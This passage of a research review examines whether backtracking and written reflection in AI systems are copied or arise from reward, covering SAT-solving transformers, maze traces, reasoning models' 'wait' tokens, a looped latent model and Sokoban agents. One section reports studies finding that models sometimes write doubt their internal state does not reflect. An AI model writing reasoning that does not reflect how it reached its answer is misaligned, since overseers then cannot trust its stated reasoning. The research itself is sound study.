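A model that has learned to go back may still do so at the wrong time. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, tested this with a decision that should be very easy. In their main puzzle, 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. Suppose one condition is that A and B can't both be true, and another is that at least one of these holds: A is false, B is true, or C is false. If the search sets A to true, B must be false. If it then sets C to true, it violates the second condition and has to go back and make C false.

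In these experiments, a separate program worked out the consequences of each choice and exposed any contradiction. The transformer, with about 6 million parameters, chose the next variable and value or wrote a token to backtrack. The right time to backtrack depends only on the current state of the puzzle, which already shows any contradiction. A simple network that received only the current state solved 99.2% of the puzzles. Transformers trained on full search traces did far worse.

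The first is that the information they need can be spread across a long trace. The researchers showed this with a simpler task in which a model explores a tree and may return from a fork only after it has visited every branch. If the trace doesn't list the visited branches in one place, the model has to find them all in the earlier text. If it finds each one with probability *r*, it finds all *k* with probability *r<sup>k</sup>*. At 99% per branch, that is 96% for 4 branches but 28% for 128. Listing the visited branches again at every step solved the problem.

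The second reason is that a model can base its decision on how it reached the current state instead of the state itself. Phua and colleagues call this "history entanglement". They collected 28,420 pairs in which two different searches had reached exactly the same state. An ordinary transformer chose the same action for both searches in only about 71% of the pairs, though the correct decision about whether to go back was the same for both searches in each pair. Next-token training rewards anything that helps predict the next line, and the earlier steps in the training traces happened to provide clues.

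The remedy was Selective State Attention, which changes the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. A step can draw on the original puzzle and the description of the current state, but not on earlier steps, so the model has to choose the same action for identical states. The table shows the share of 3-SAT puzzles solved with the full trace left in place and with earlier steps removed.

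| Model and training | Full trace kept | Earlier steps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, full traces | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Selective State Attention, full traces | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, 100,000 separate states | not tested | 93.0% |

The first model never trained on traces with the earlier steps removed, so its 4.8% overstates its weakness in normal use. The last row is more informative because it shows that ordinary transformers can learn the right rule, though training on full traces led them to learn a different one. The new attention did little to improve solve rates when the full trace was kept. Phua and colleagues attribute this to text positions beyond any the model had trained on.

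A model can thus imitate thousands of well-timed backtracks and still not learn when to backtrack. Neither the wording nor the frequency of its backtracking would reveal this weakness of copying. Phua and colleagues suggest that language models searching through their own reasoning might fail in the same way, but they tested only small models trained without RL. Their remedy also requires each step to fully describe the current state, including the alternatives already tried. A chain of thought seldom does this, so a language model that ignored its earlier steps would lose the record of which approaches had failed.

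The model also relied heavily on the separate program, without which every model solved almost nothing. The researchers also tried to teach models to recognise a hopeless position before any contradiction appeared, but this brought no benefit. Such early recognition would be closer to what people do when they doubt a line of reasoning.

### Traces that have nothing to do with the maze

Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues questioned whether the content of a search trace matters. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), they trained transformers from scratch to solve mazes by writing an A\* trace and then a path. They also wrote a program to check every step of the trace, so they could tell whether a correct path had followed from a correct search. Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path.

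They then trained models on corrupted traces that were unrelated to the maze but kept the correct path at the end. These models solved mazes about as well as those trained on correct traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that reviews this line of work, suggests that a model may benefit from a consistent pattern in its training data rather than from the meaning of the trace.

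If so, a transformer can write well-formed backtracking that contributes nothing to its answer. It may work out the path internally while it writes, which would fit the finding that models can learn to solve mazes from solutions alone. A maze trace with many abandoned routes is therefore weak evidence that the model needed to backtrack to solve the maze.

This is harder to apply to Countdown, where the solution is the last branch of the search, so a trace about other numbers can't contain a correct answer. The earlier experiments with placeholder tokens and shuffled examples also suggest that a trace's content matters. The shuffled examples differ from the corrupted maze traces, though, because they led to the wrong answer, while the maze traces still led to the right path. Content probably matters most when the model builds its answer from what it has written.

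The position paper also argues that there is little reason to expect outcome-reward RL to make traces more valid, because the reward depends only on the answer. That is reasonable for mazes. In Countdown, however, an arithmetic error usually makes the answer wrong, so the reward does affect the steps. Gandhi and colleagues found that their model made fewer arithmetic errors in its searches after further training for correct answers.

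### Doing better than the search that generated the data

Models can evidently learn to backtrack without any human text. But their training data included backtracking by search algorithms that people designed, so the models were still copying. The convergence explanation, that any hard enough task would produce reflection, gains support only if reward leads a model to search in ways it was never shown.

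Gandhi and colleagues looked for this by training their search model further in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts at the training puzzles and repeated the process three times. In the second, they used a form of RL that rewarded correct and short searches. The first method raised accuracy on new puzzles by about 5 percentage points, and the second by about 6.

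The improved models also solved about 36% of 10,000 selected training puzzles that the original traces had failed to solve. Many of these may not have required a new kind of search, because each puzzle had only one trace and another of the 12 programs might have solved it. A second set of 10,000 puzzles is a better test because none of the programs could solve them, and the models solved about 4% of that set.

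Even that result is less impressive than it sounds, because the programs were deliberately limited. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that an exhaustive search can produce traces too long for the model to read, so the original researchers used shortcuts that made the searches shorter but less successful.

Lehnert and colleagues improved their Sokoban model in a similar way. The model attempted each training puzzle 32 times, and they replaced the original trace in the training data with the shortest attempt that reached an optimal solution, if that attempt was shorter than the original. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7% of the test puzzles, with traces 26.8% shorter on average than those of A\*.

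Searchformer improved on A\* only by producing shorter traces. A\* always finds an optimal solution given enough time, while Searchformer failed to find one for about 6% of problems. The researchers also selected directly for short traces, and checked only whether each one ended in an optimal solution. Given what Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues found with mazes, a shorter trace might be a more efficient search, or it might just leave out steps the model no longer had to write to reach a solution.

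The best evidence of improvement comes from Qin and colleagues, who trained their backtracking model on Countdown with GRPO, using the same puzzles as before and rewarding only correct solutions. The model solved 51% of 200 new puzzles before RL and nearly 70% afterwards. The depth-first search that generated its training data solved 57%. After RL, the puzzles the model could solve within a given number of wrong attempts also overlapped less with those the depth-first search could solve. Its training data had no examples of a better search, so the reward must have produced the change.

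The convergence explanation would predict this for a model that can already backtrack. But 57% was not hard to beat, because the algorithm's shortcut sometimes discarded the right branch early and ended the search. A model could improve just by learning not to stop too soon. The overlap between solved puzzles shows that the model searched differently, but not how. The direct model, which was trained without search traces, had already reached about the same accuracy before RL by making many attempts.

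Qin and colleagues also applied GRPO to the direct model, which comes closer to testing whether reward can produce backtracking without examples of it. The model's training data contained no human text and no dead ends, and many first attempts at the game fail. After RL, the model solved just over 40% of the test puzzles on its first attempt, all of them puzzles it could previously solve within 64 attempts. Its answers also became less varied, so further attempts helped less than before. RL had improved the model's first attempts, but there was no sign that it had learned to backtrack.

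This is weak evidence against the strongest form of the convergence explanation. The direct model's training had not encouraged it to return to an earlier choice, so it may have had no backtracking for reward to reinforce, unlike the models in the theorems on RL and backtracking. Countdown also takes just three moves, and the direct model had trained with a limit of 512 tokens, which left little room for a long search. Sudoku would be a fairer test. Researchers could train a direct model on solved puzzles, allow it long answers, and apply RL on progressively harder puzzles to see whether it starts to undo its own moves.

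## Whether written reflection corrects errors, and revision without words

Some of the small models trained on search traces wrote steps that contributed nothing to their answers, and the same may be true of "wait" and "let me check" in large reasoning models. If a model has only copied a style from its training text, its reflection should seldom change an answer, and removing it should reduce accuracy only slightly. Reflection that helps the model solve problems should tend to come after errors and correct some of them.

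These tests are only indirect evidence of where reflection comes from. A model can copy useful reflection from human text. Reflection that corrects nothing can also survive reinforcement learning (RL), because GRPO credits every token of a right answer, including a needless check. But the convergence explanation requires reflection to be useful at least some of the time, since reward would not otherwise favour it.

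### How often reflection changes an answer

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after they reach it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark every line that offered a candidate answer. Human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of 426 marks. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

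More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is, because a model that has already reached the right answer has nothing to correct and may confirm it several times. The method also misses any revision before the first answer, such as fixing a slip halfway through the algebra, because Kang and colleagues count it as forward reasoning.

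d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in a chain of thought. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and tested them at regular intervals on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. A trace counted as containing a shift if it had a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had changed its strategy. Only about 6% of more than a million traces did, and shifts became no more common as training went on.

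On mathematics, the traces with shifts were much less accurate than the others.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy without a shift | With a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7% | 28.2% |

The paper's headline comparison for the smallest model is less informative. Across all three tasks, accuracy was 2.6% for traces with a shift and 16.4% for traces without one, but about 83% of the shifted traces come from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without a shift. On crosswords, traces with shifts were more accurate (20.1% against 9.6%), although the difference was not statistically reliable when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue.

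Harder problems account for part of the gap in mathematics. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the smallest model's gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. As with R1-Zero, the remaining gap does not show that shifts do harm, because shifts may be more likely when an attempt is already going wrong.

Their results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to use. They report its rate of shifts as at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another. R1 also solved only about 53% of MATH-500, a test on which Kang and colleagues report scores above 95% for the best models, so something in the set-up probably lowered its score.

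### Whether written doubt matches internal doubt

A model that writes "wait" when its internal state already points firmly to one answer is only acting out doubt. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reasoning Theater*, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, a large open model from OpenAI. They trained probes to predict each model's final multiple-choice answer from its hidden states partway through a chain of thought. A separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read only the text so far and reported whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

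On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, the probes could usually predict the answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, R1's probe and the outside reader improved at nearly the same pace, so the written steps seemed to help the model reach its answer. GPT-OSS showed a similar but smaller contrast between the two tests.

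Two of R1's answers illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model was over 90% confident in one option before it wrote anything. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but its confidence did not change. On a question about Python 3, the probe's initial prediction was the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

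Boppana and colleagues counted backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realisations in R1's answers to MMLU-Redux. In the 215 traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, R1 wrote 0.020 of these turns per paragraph (about one every 50 paragraphs), compared with 0.045 in the other 307. The rate was therefore only about twice as high in the traces where confidence dropped, although they write in their abstract that turns occur "almost exclusively" where belief shifts a lot.

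The timing is even less clear. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration soon after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern disappeared on the harder questions, and in GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. These results changed substantially with the size of the time window, so they can't establish whether the written reconsiderations describe a change of mind or help cause it.

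Other evidence also points to a link between reflection and errors, though a loose one. In the planted-error test, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often after errors, but also after many correct steps. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when a reflection merely confirms a correct step, models assign its first word a lower probability than they assign the first word of other reflections. Blocking only the low-probability uses of "wait" shortened answers without reducing performance. The probability a model assigns to "wait" therefore gives some indication of whether the check is worth making.

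### Removing reflection and adding it

Removing reflection gives more direct evidence than counting it. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to recognise the first candidate answer and used it to stop Qwen3-8B there. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the net share of errors that the rest of the reasoning would have removed.

| Test | Accuracy when stopped at first answer | Accuracy with full reasoning | Share of errors removed |
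|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

Reflection looks considerably more useful here than in the count of unchanged answers. It removed between a seventh and a half of the errors, although stopping early used about 30% fewer tokens. These shares may be too high, because a detector that fired before the model had reached an answer would cut off ordinary reasoning as well as reflection. The MATH-500 figure also rests on a difference of only about 15 problems.

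Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped models from writing 17 words common in reflection, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify". The table gives accuracy without and then with the ban for three models trained with RL.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% |
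| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |

Answers became 13% to 31% shorter. Each year's AIME test set has only 30 problems, and the models attempted each problem five times, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Prompting QwQ-32B to skip its reasoning altogether did far more damage, cutting its score on AIME 2025 to 40%.

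The ban did not stop the models from reflecting. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B without the banned words still rejected a false root and substituted its solution into both original equations. With the words available, it went through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment therefore shows that these models can do without the usual form of reflection, but it gives little evidence about whether they can do without the ability to reflect. Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model, which learned to verify and backtrack almost without writing "wait", also suggests that models can reflect without the usual words.

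Three smaller Qwen3 models, trained to reason on a larger model's output, fared much worse. Their accuracy fell by over 5 points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues infer that models trained by imitation depend on the wording, while models trained with RL can work without it. This would fit the mixed view well, since a model that copies the habit of checking may learn the check and the word that introduces it together. But the models trained by imitation had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the RL model had 32 billion, and smaller models may be worse at rephrasing their reasoning without "but" and "check".

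Adding reflection can help too. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each question, then queried it again with a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains where the model had been most uncertain. Accuracy improved by less than half a point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

In mathematics, the second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The model corrected 23% of its initially wrong answers and spoiled 23% of its initially right ones. Its accuracy rose overall because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that was already right half the time would gain almost nothing. The decision to reconsider came from the prompt, and the model seems to have had only a limited ability to identify which answers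 needed correcting.

### What models learn from reflective examples

Training on long reflective traces makes models better, which is odd if reflection after the first answer does so little. To investigate, Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on each version, with the same number of training tokens every time.

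Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of this gain (3.75 points) came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections. RL had a similar effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1.

Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with many reflections shows a model several ways to solve the same problem. Alternatively, the model may have learned to check itself before committing to an answer, which their method would record as a better first try. But first answers did not get longer, and many more checks would probably have lengthened them.

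Kang and colleagues also varied how many of the training traces corrected a wrong answer, from none to all of them. The proportion made no clear difference to the trained models, which turned a wrong candidate into a right one at the next attempt only about 4% to 6% of the time. This is some evidence against a simple version of the copying explanation, in which models learn to repair errors by reading repairs. Ye and colleagues found large benefits from corrections, but they included them in the training data from the start and placed each one directly after its mistake. In Kang and colleagues' traces, a single corrected answer may be surrounded by thousands of other tokens, and even the "uncorrected" traces may contain many smaller repairs before the first answer.

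### Second attempts at an open-ended task

In mathematics, a model can help check its work by substituting a solution back into an equation. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a task with no single answer, which was to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Psychologists use this test to see whether people override a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

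A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, and could not copy an existing item from the test. The models had to invent questions in half the sessions and find suitable trick questions from elsewhere in the other half. Three language models judged the questions. After a failure, the model was told which questions had failed, then explained why, wrote itself advice and tried again. The models reflected on request and with outside feedback, so the findings may not carry over to reflection within a chain of thought.

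The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but a second attempt with the same 23% chance of success would alone have raised it to about 41%. The two versions of the task differ on this measure.

| Task | Valid at first | Expected from a blind second try | Valid after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Find existing questions | 29% | 49% | 60% |

The expected figures are rough, since a session that failed once was probably harder than average. Judging by them, reflection seems to have helped when the models chose among existing questions, but little or not at all when they had to invent them. Simply telling a model to replace its failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

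When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first 85% of the time, against 75% expected by chance. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a riddle about lily pads that double in area each day and said it was not part of the test, although it is one of the test's standard items. After being told that the question had failed, the model proposed the riddle again with the same justification. It had written about the right rule, but its check relied on the same mistaken belief that had produced the error.

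### How far difficulty explains the disagreement

Boppana and colleagues found that written reasoning contributes more to the answer on hard questions, whereas Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy ones. Both findings can be true because the first answer comes at different points in the text. On an easy question, a model reaches its answer early and spends much of the remaining text confirming it. On a hard one, the first answer comes late, so most useful changes of mind probably happen before it, where Kang and colleagues do not look for them.

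The gap between a model's internal and written answers depends on how hard the question is for that model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, Boppana and colleagues found a smaller gap in small versions of R1 than in larger ones, because the small models more often had to work the answer out.

The benefit also disappears when problems are extremely hard. Rush Hour puzzles led to far more changes of strategy than mathematics problems did, but almost no correct answers, as one would expect if a second try is no more likely to succeed than the first. This matches the earlier calculation, in which checking helps most when a model is right about half the time.

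Difficulty does not explain everything. On MATH-500, answers with shifts were less accurate than those without, by 7 points among the fifth of answers where the model was least certain and by 23 points among the rest. The lily-pad riddle is not hard, but the model failed it because it lacked a reliable way to check its claim. The studies also used models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and counted different things as reflection. Their results are easiest to reconcile if reflection works when a model is unsure and can test its answer, and is mostly habit otherwise.

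### Revision in a looped model

If models can revise without the usual words, they might also revise without writing anything. Researchers can study this in latent reasoning models, which repeatedly update an internal state before they produce a word. Cui and Ye (2026) examined one such model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*.

Huginn has three parts. Two opening layers, *P*, turn the text *x* into a hidden state. A block of four layers, *R*, then transforms that state again and again, and two closing layers, *C*, turn the result into probabilities for the next word:

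*h*<sub>0</sub> = *P*(*x*), *h<sub>i</sub>* = *R*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>), *p<sub>i</sub>* = softmax(*C*(*h<sub>i</sub>*))

Here *i* counts the passes through the block, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Huginn's developers varied the number of passes at random during training, so the closing layers learned to decode the state after any pass. Instead of relying on a probe, Cui and Ye could therefore apply *C* after every pass to get the answer the model itself would have given if it had stopped there.

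They wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and ran the model for 30 passes, with the options in 25 different orders. One question explains that starfish are not fish and asks how they are classified. The model began with its probability spread across the options, moved towards "fish", and then switched to the right answer, "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as measured by a separate program that compares sentences. The new answer was correct 52% of the time.

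The model also used more passes on harder choices. Its probabilities took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were silly. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes.

### Reversals and ordinary refinement

These results show that Huginn's best guess often changes for the better, but they are weaker evidence of reflection than Cui and Ye suggest when they describe a model able "to be wrong, notice, and recover". A guess can improve without any part of the model noticing that the earlier one was wrong. Suppose that each pass adds some evidence for each option. The first passes might add evidence from the resemblance between "starfish" and "fish", and passes soon after might add evidence from zoology. The best guess would then change from "fish" to "echinoderm" even though no part of the model had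 examined or judged the first guess. Plausible wrong options would also take longer to fall behind, which would explain the extra passes.

The training method may encourage this pattern because the model might have to answer after only a few passes, so it does better if it makes a quick guess early and improves it later. If the quick guess is wrong and the later one is firm enough, the change counts as a reversal.

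Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal, and conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. But this is a correlation, and the model may reverse itself mostly on questions whose answers it knows. Accuracy was also modest even in cases with a reversal. It should be about 52%, because the second option in a reversal is by definition the final answer. If the 34% is a relative difference, accuracy in the remaining cases was about 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

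The breakdown of abandoned answers has no entry for reversals that abandoned the right answer. The most similar wrong option accounts for 72%, the next for 22% and the least similar for 6%, which adds up to 100%. Huginn may never have abandoned a right answer, which would be remarkable, or Cui and Ye may have excluded those reversals, in which case the breakdown can't show how often revision made an answer worse. Because the comparison includes only three wrong options, the share expected by chance is a third, not the quarter they give, though 72% is far above either.

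It is unclear whether other latent reasoning models behave the same way, because Huginn is a single small model and the questions are few and artificial. Cui and Ye describe larger models and open-ended tasks as untested.

Huginn learned from human text, so the main difficulty in separating the two explanations remains. But while a model that writes "wait" could have copied how people word a correction, human text contains no examples of what a hidden state should look like between passes. Training scored only the words that Huginn predicted at the end. Its reversals must therefore have developed because they helped with prediction, or as a by-product of something that did, even if the knowledge behind them came from people. This modestly supports the version of the convergence explanation in which prediction is the hard task, provided that the reversals involve some judgement of the earlier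 guess.

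## Agents and animals that learn without human text

Huginn learned from human text, and the small backtracking transformers learned from search programs that people wrote. But some game-playing agents learn only from the state of a game and a reward, without demonstrations, so if they revise their own steps, they can't have copied the habit. Animals don't learn from text either, although their behaviour is harder to interpret.

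### A puzzle agent with no built-in search

Researchers have also used Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle on which Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers, to study agents that learn from reward alone. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The training was model-free, meaning the agent had no model of the game for trying out moves before making them.

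Their best agent is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and three layers of the network update it three times before every move. The network has no built-in search procedure, but the repeated updates allow several rounds of calculation before each move. The table compares the agent with other networks on new levels after a billion steps of training.

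| Network | New levels solved |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a memory laid out like the board | 99% |
| Large feedforward network (ResNet) | 96% |
| Simpler feedforward network | 92% |
| Network designed to simulate future moves | 84% |
| Recurrent, with a memory not laid out like the board | 74% |

A high score doesn't prove that an agent plans, because it may have learned good rules of thumb. Guez and colleagues tested whether their agent could use extra time. They made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more computation but no new information. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory gained nothing, though it had trained on the same task with the same reward. The difficulty of the task was therefore not enough to produce this ability in every network.

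Agents trained on 900,000 levels solved a larger share of their training levels than agents trained on only 1,000 did. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection includes enough easy levels to prepare an agent for harder ones. This agrees with Ran-Milo and colleagues' result on mixing easy and hard problems.

### Plans inside the network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans in the memory of a similar agent. A probe was trained to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The probe predicted far better from the agent's memory than from the board, so the agent had already computed something about its future moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports over 90% accuracy in predicting box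 movements up to 50 steps ahead in another agent of the same design.

To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues also altered the plans in its memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then removed the short route from the plan and added the first step of the long one. When they changed the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels. The agent's memory therefore contained a plan that guided its moves.

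The agent built its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed some of them along the way. In one example, it first planned to push a box along an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer route. In another, it changed which box it planned to push to which target. Bush and colleagues compare this with the "aha moments" of DeepSeek-R1. But their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from individual examples, which don't show how often a plan changes because the agent has detected a fault in it.

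### Abandoning a blocked path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces such changes to a mechanism in the weights of the agent from the 2024 study. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of these hold plans. Many of the 59 each represent one direction of movement. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square.

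A plan begins with high numbers next to a box or a target. Certain weights then extend the path one square at a time by copying each high number to the next square. Where the path meets a wall, the network places a negative number. The same weights carry this negative number back along the path, where it cancels the last few steps so that another route can replace them. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both plans stayed active.

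When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They also found the path-extending weights and the competition between directions in four other networks they trained separately.

This is backtracking in the sense used for language models. No one showed the network an example of it, and the reward depended only on the boxes and the number of steps, so this is the clearest case in which reward alone has led a system to revise its own intermediate steps. But the designers helped by giving the network a memory that matches the board, which makes a path easy to extend or erase, and a language model revising an argument has no such map of where each step leads.

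### Extra steps taken to think

The agent also learned to delay. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, though each step reduced its reward. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

They compared steps within cycles with other steps equally far into a level. When a cycle began, the agent's plan matched its later moves less well than usual, with a score of 51% compared with 68%. During the cycle, the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers retrained the agent with an option to do nothing, at a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced many of its circular walks with standing still. The agent therefore seems to walk in circles mainly to gain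 time.

Delaying when a plan is poor looks like monitoring followed by control, in Nelson and Narens's terms. A simpler explanation is that an unfinished plan doesn't yet favour any push, so the agent moves about harmlessly until one does. The agent would then gain time when it needed it without estimating how good its plan was. The experiments show what the delay achieves, but they don't identify what triggers it.

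### Planning and checking a plan

An agent plans if it chooses actions by predicting where they will lead. To check a plan, it must also test one it has already formed and change it if the test fails. The benefit from extra time is evidence of planning but not of checking, because a half-finished plan will improve as the agent completes it, even if the agent never examines the finished part. Huginn's changing answers raised the same problem.

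The cancelling of blocked paths is better evidence of checking, because the network detects a specific fault in a path and changes the path as a result. But it tests only whether a box can move through a square, and the same weights build the plan and correct it. These studies give no evidence that the network also assesses its own way of planning.

The agent doesn't seem to compare complete plans either. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a signal representing the value of each rival plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the best. The later analysis of its weights supports this. Although training penalised every step, the numbers in the plan channels don't reflect path length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but only because that route connects box and target first, and Taufeeque and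 colleagues made it take the longer one.

When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it, much as language models recover from planted errors. However, the agent sees the whole board again at every step, so it may have made a new plan without finding anything wrong with the old one. Essential AI's measure of implicit reflection had the same weakness.

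AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is a more famous example of learning without human games, but it is weaker evidence for convergence because people designed its search method. The same is true of its successor MuZero, which, as Bush and colleagues explain, applies an existing planning algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, to a model of its environment. Both programs try a line of play, estimate how good the outcome is, and spend less time on that line if the estimate is poor. Training improved the estimates, but the designers had already supplied the procedure for turning away from a bad line.

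### Detecting a garbled message

The Sokoban agents checked their plans against the board. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied whether agents would learn to check their own output. They trained pairs of small recurrent networks on a cooperative game that lasts ten steps. Each agent sees its private state, one of three values, only at the first step. At every step, it must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's, so it has to remember its own state and communicate it to its partner.

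The agents communicate with seven tokens: six that have no meaning at first and one that stands for silence. They share a reward for correct actions, and each receives a small penalty whenever it speaks. Ten pairs learned to use the tokens, and no two pairs settled on the same code. On actions that depended on the partner's state, the agents were 91.1% accurate with communication and 33.3% accurate (the level of chance) without it.

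One step after sending a message, an agent received an echo of it, but 25% of the time a random token replaced the original. All ten pairs learned to respond to the difference. On average, an agent was 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak after a corrupted echo than after a clean one, while its partner's behaviour hardly changed. Pairs trained without an echo communicated almost as well but did not develop this response. The reward did not require agents to check their messages, so those with an echo learned to use it on their own.

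To test whether an agent would react to any extra input, even input unrelated to its own message, Wu and Xiao trained more agents with different kinds of feedback. In the yoked control, each agent received one of its own tokens from a different game, so the feedback had the same statistical pattern but was irrelevant. In the randomised control, each agent received both agents' latest tokens in random order, with no label showing which was its own. They then changed one token in an agent's feedback and measured, in percentage points, how much more likely the agent was to speak at the next step.

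| Feedback during training | Pairs | Own token changed | Partner's token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo of own message | 10 | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| Silence only | 10 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Own token from another game (yoked) | 10 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both tokens, unlabelled and in random order | 5 | +23.5 | +7.0 |

The yoked agents learned to ignore their feedback, so the response depends on the feedback being about the current message. The agents in the last row had to work out which token was theirs. They responded to changes in their partner's token too, but much less strongly.

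The new message an agent sent after a mismatch also helped its partner. At step 2, the partner's accuracy was 7.9 points higher with this message than with an unrelated token from the same agent. Agents responded more when a correction helped more. After a forced mismatch at step 1, an agent was 36 points more likely to speak, and its message raised its partner's accuracy by 25 points. By step 3, when the partner usually knew the state already, these effects had fallen to about 3 points and 1 point, respectively.

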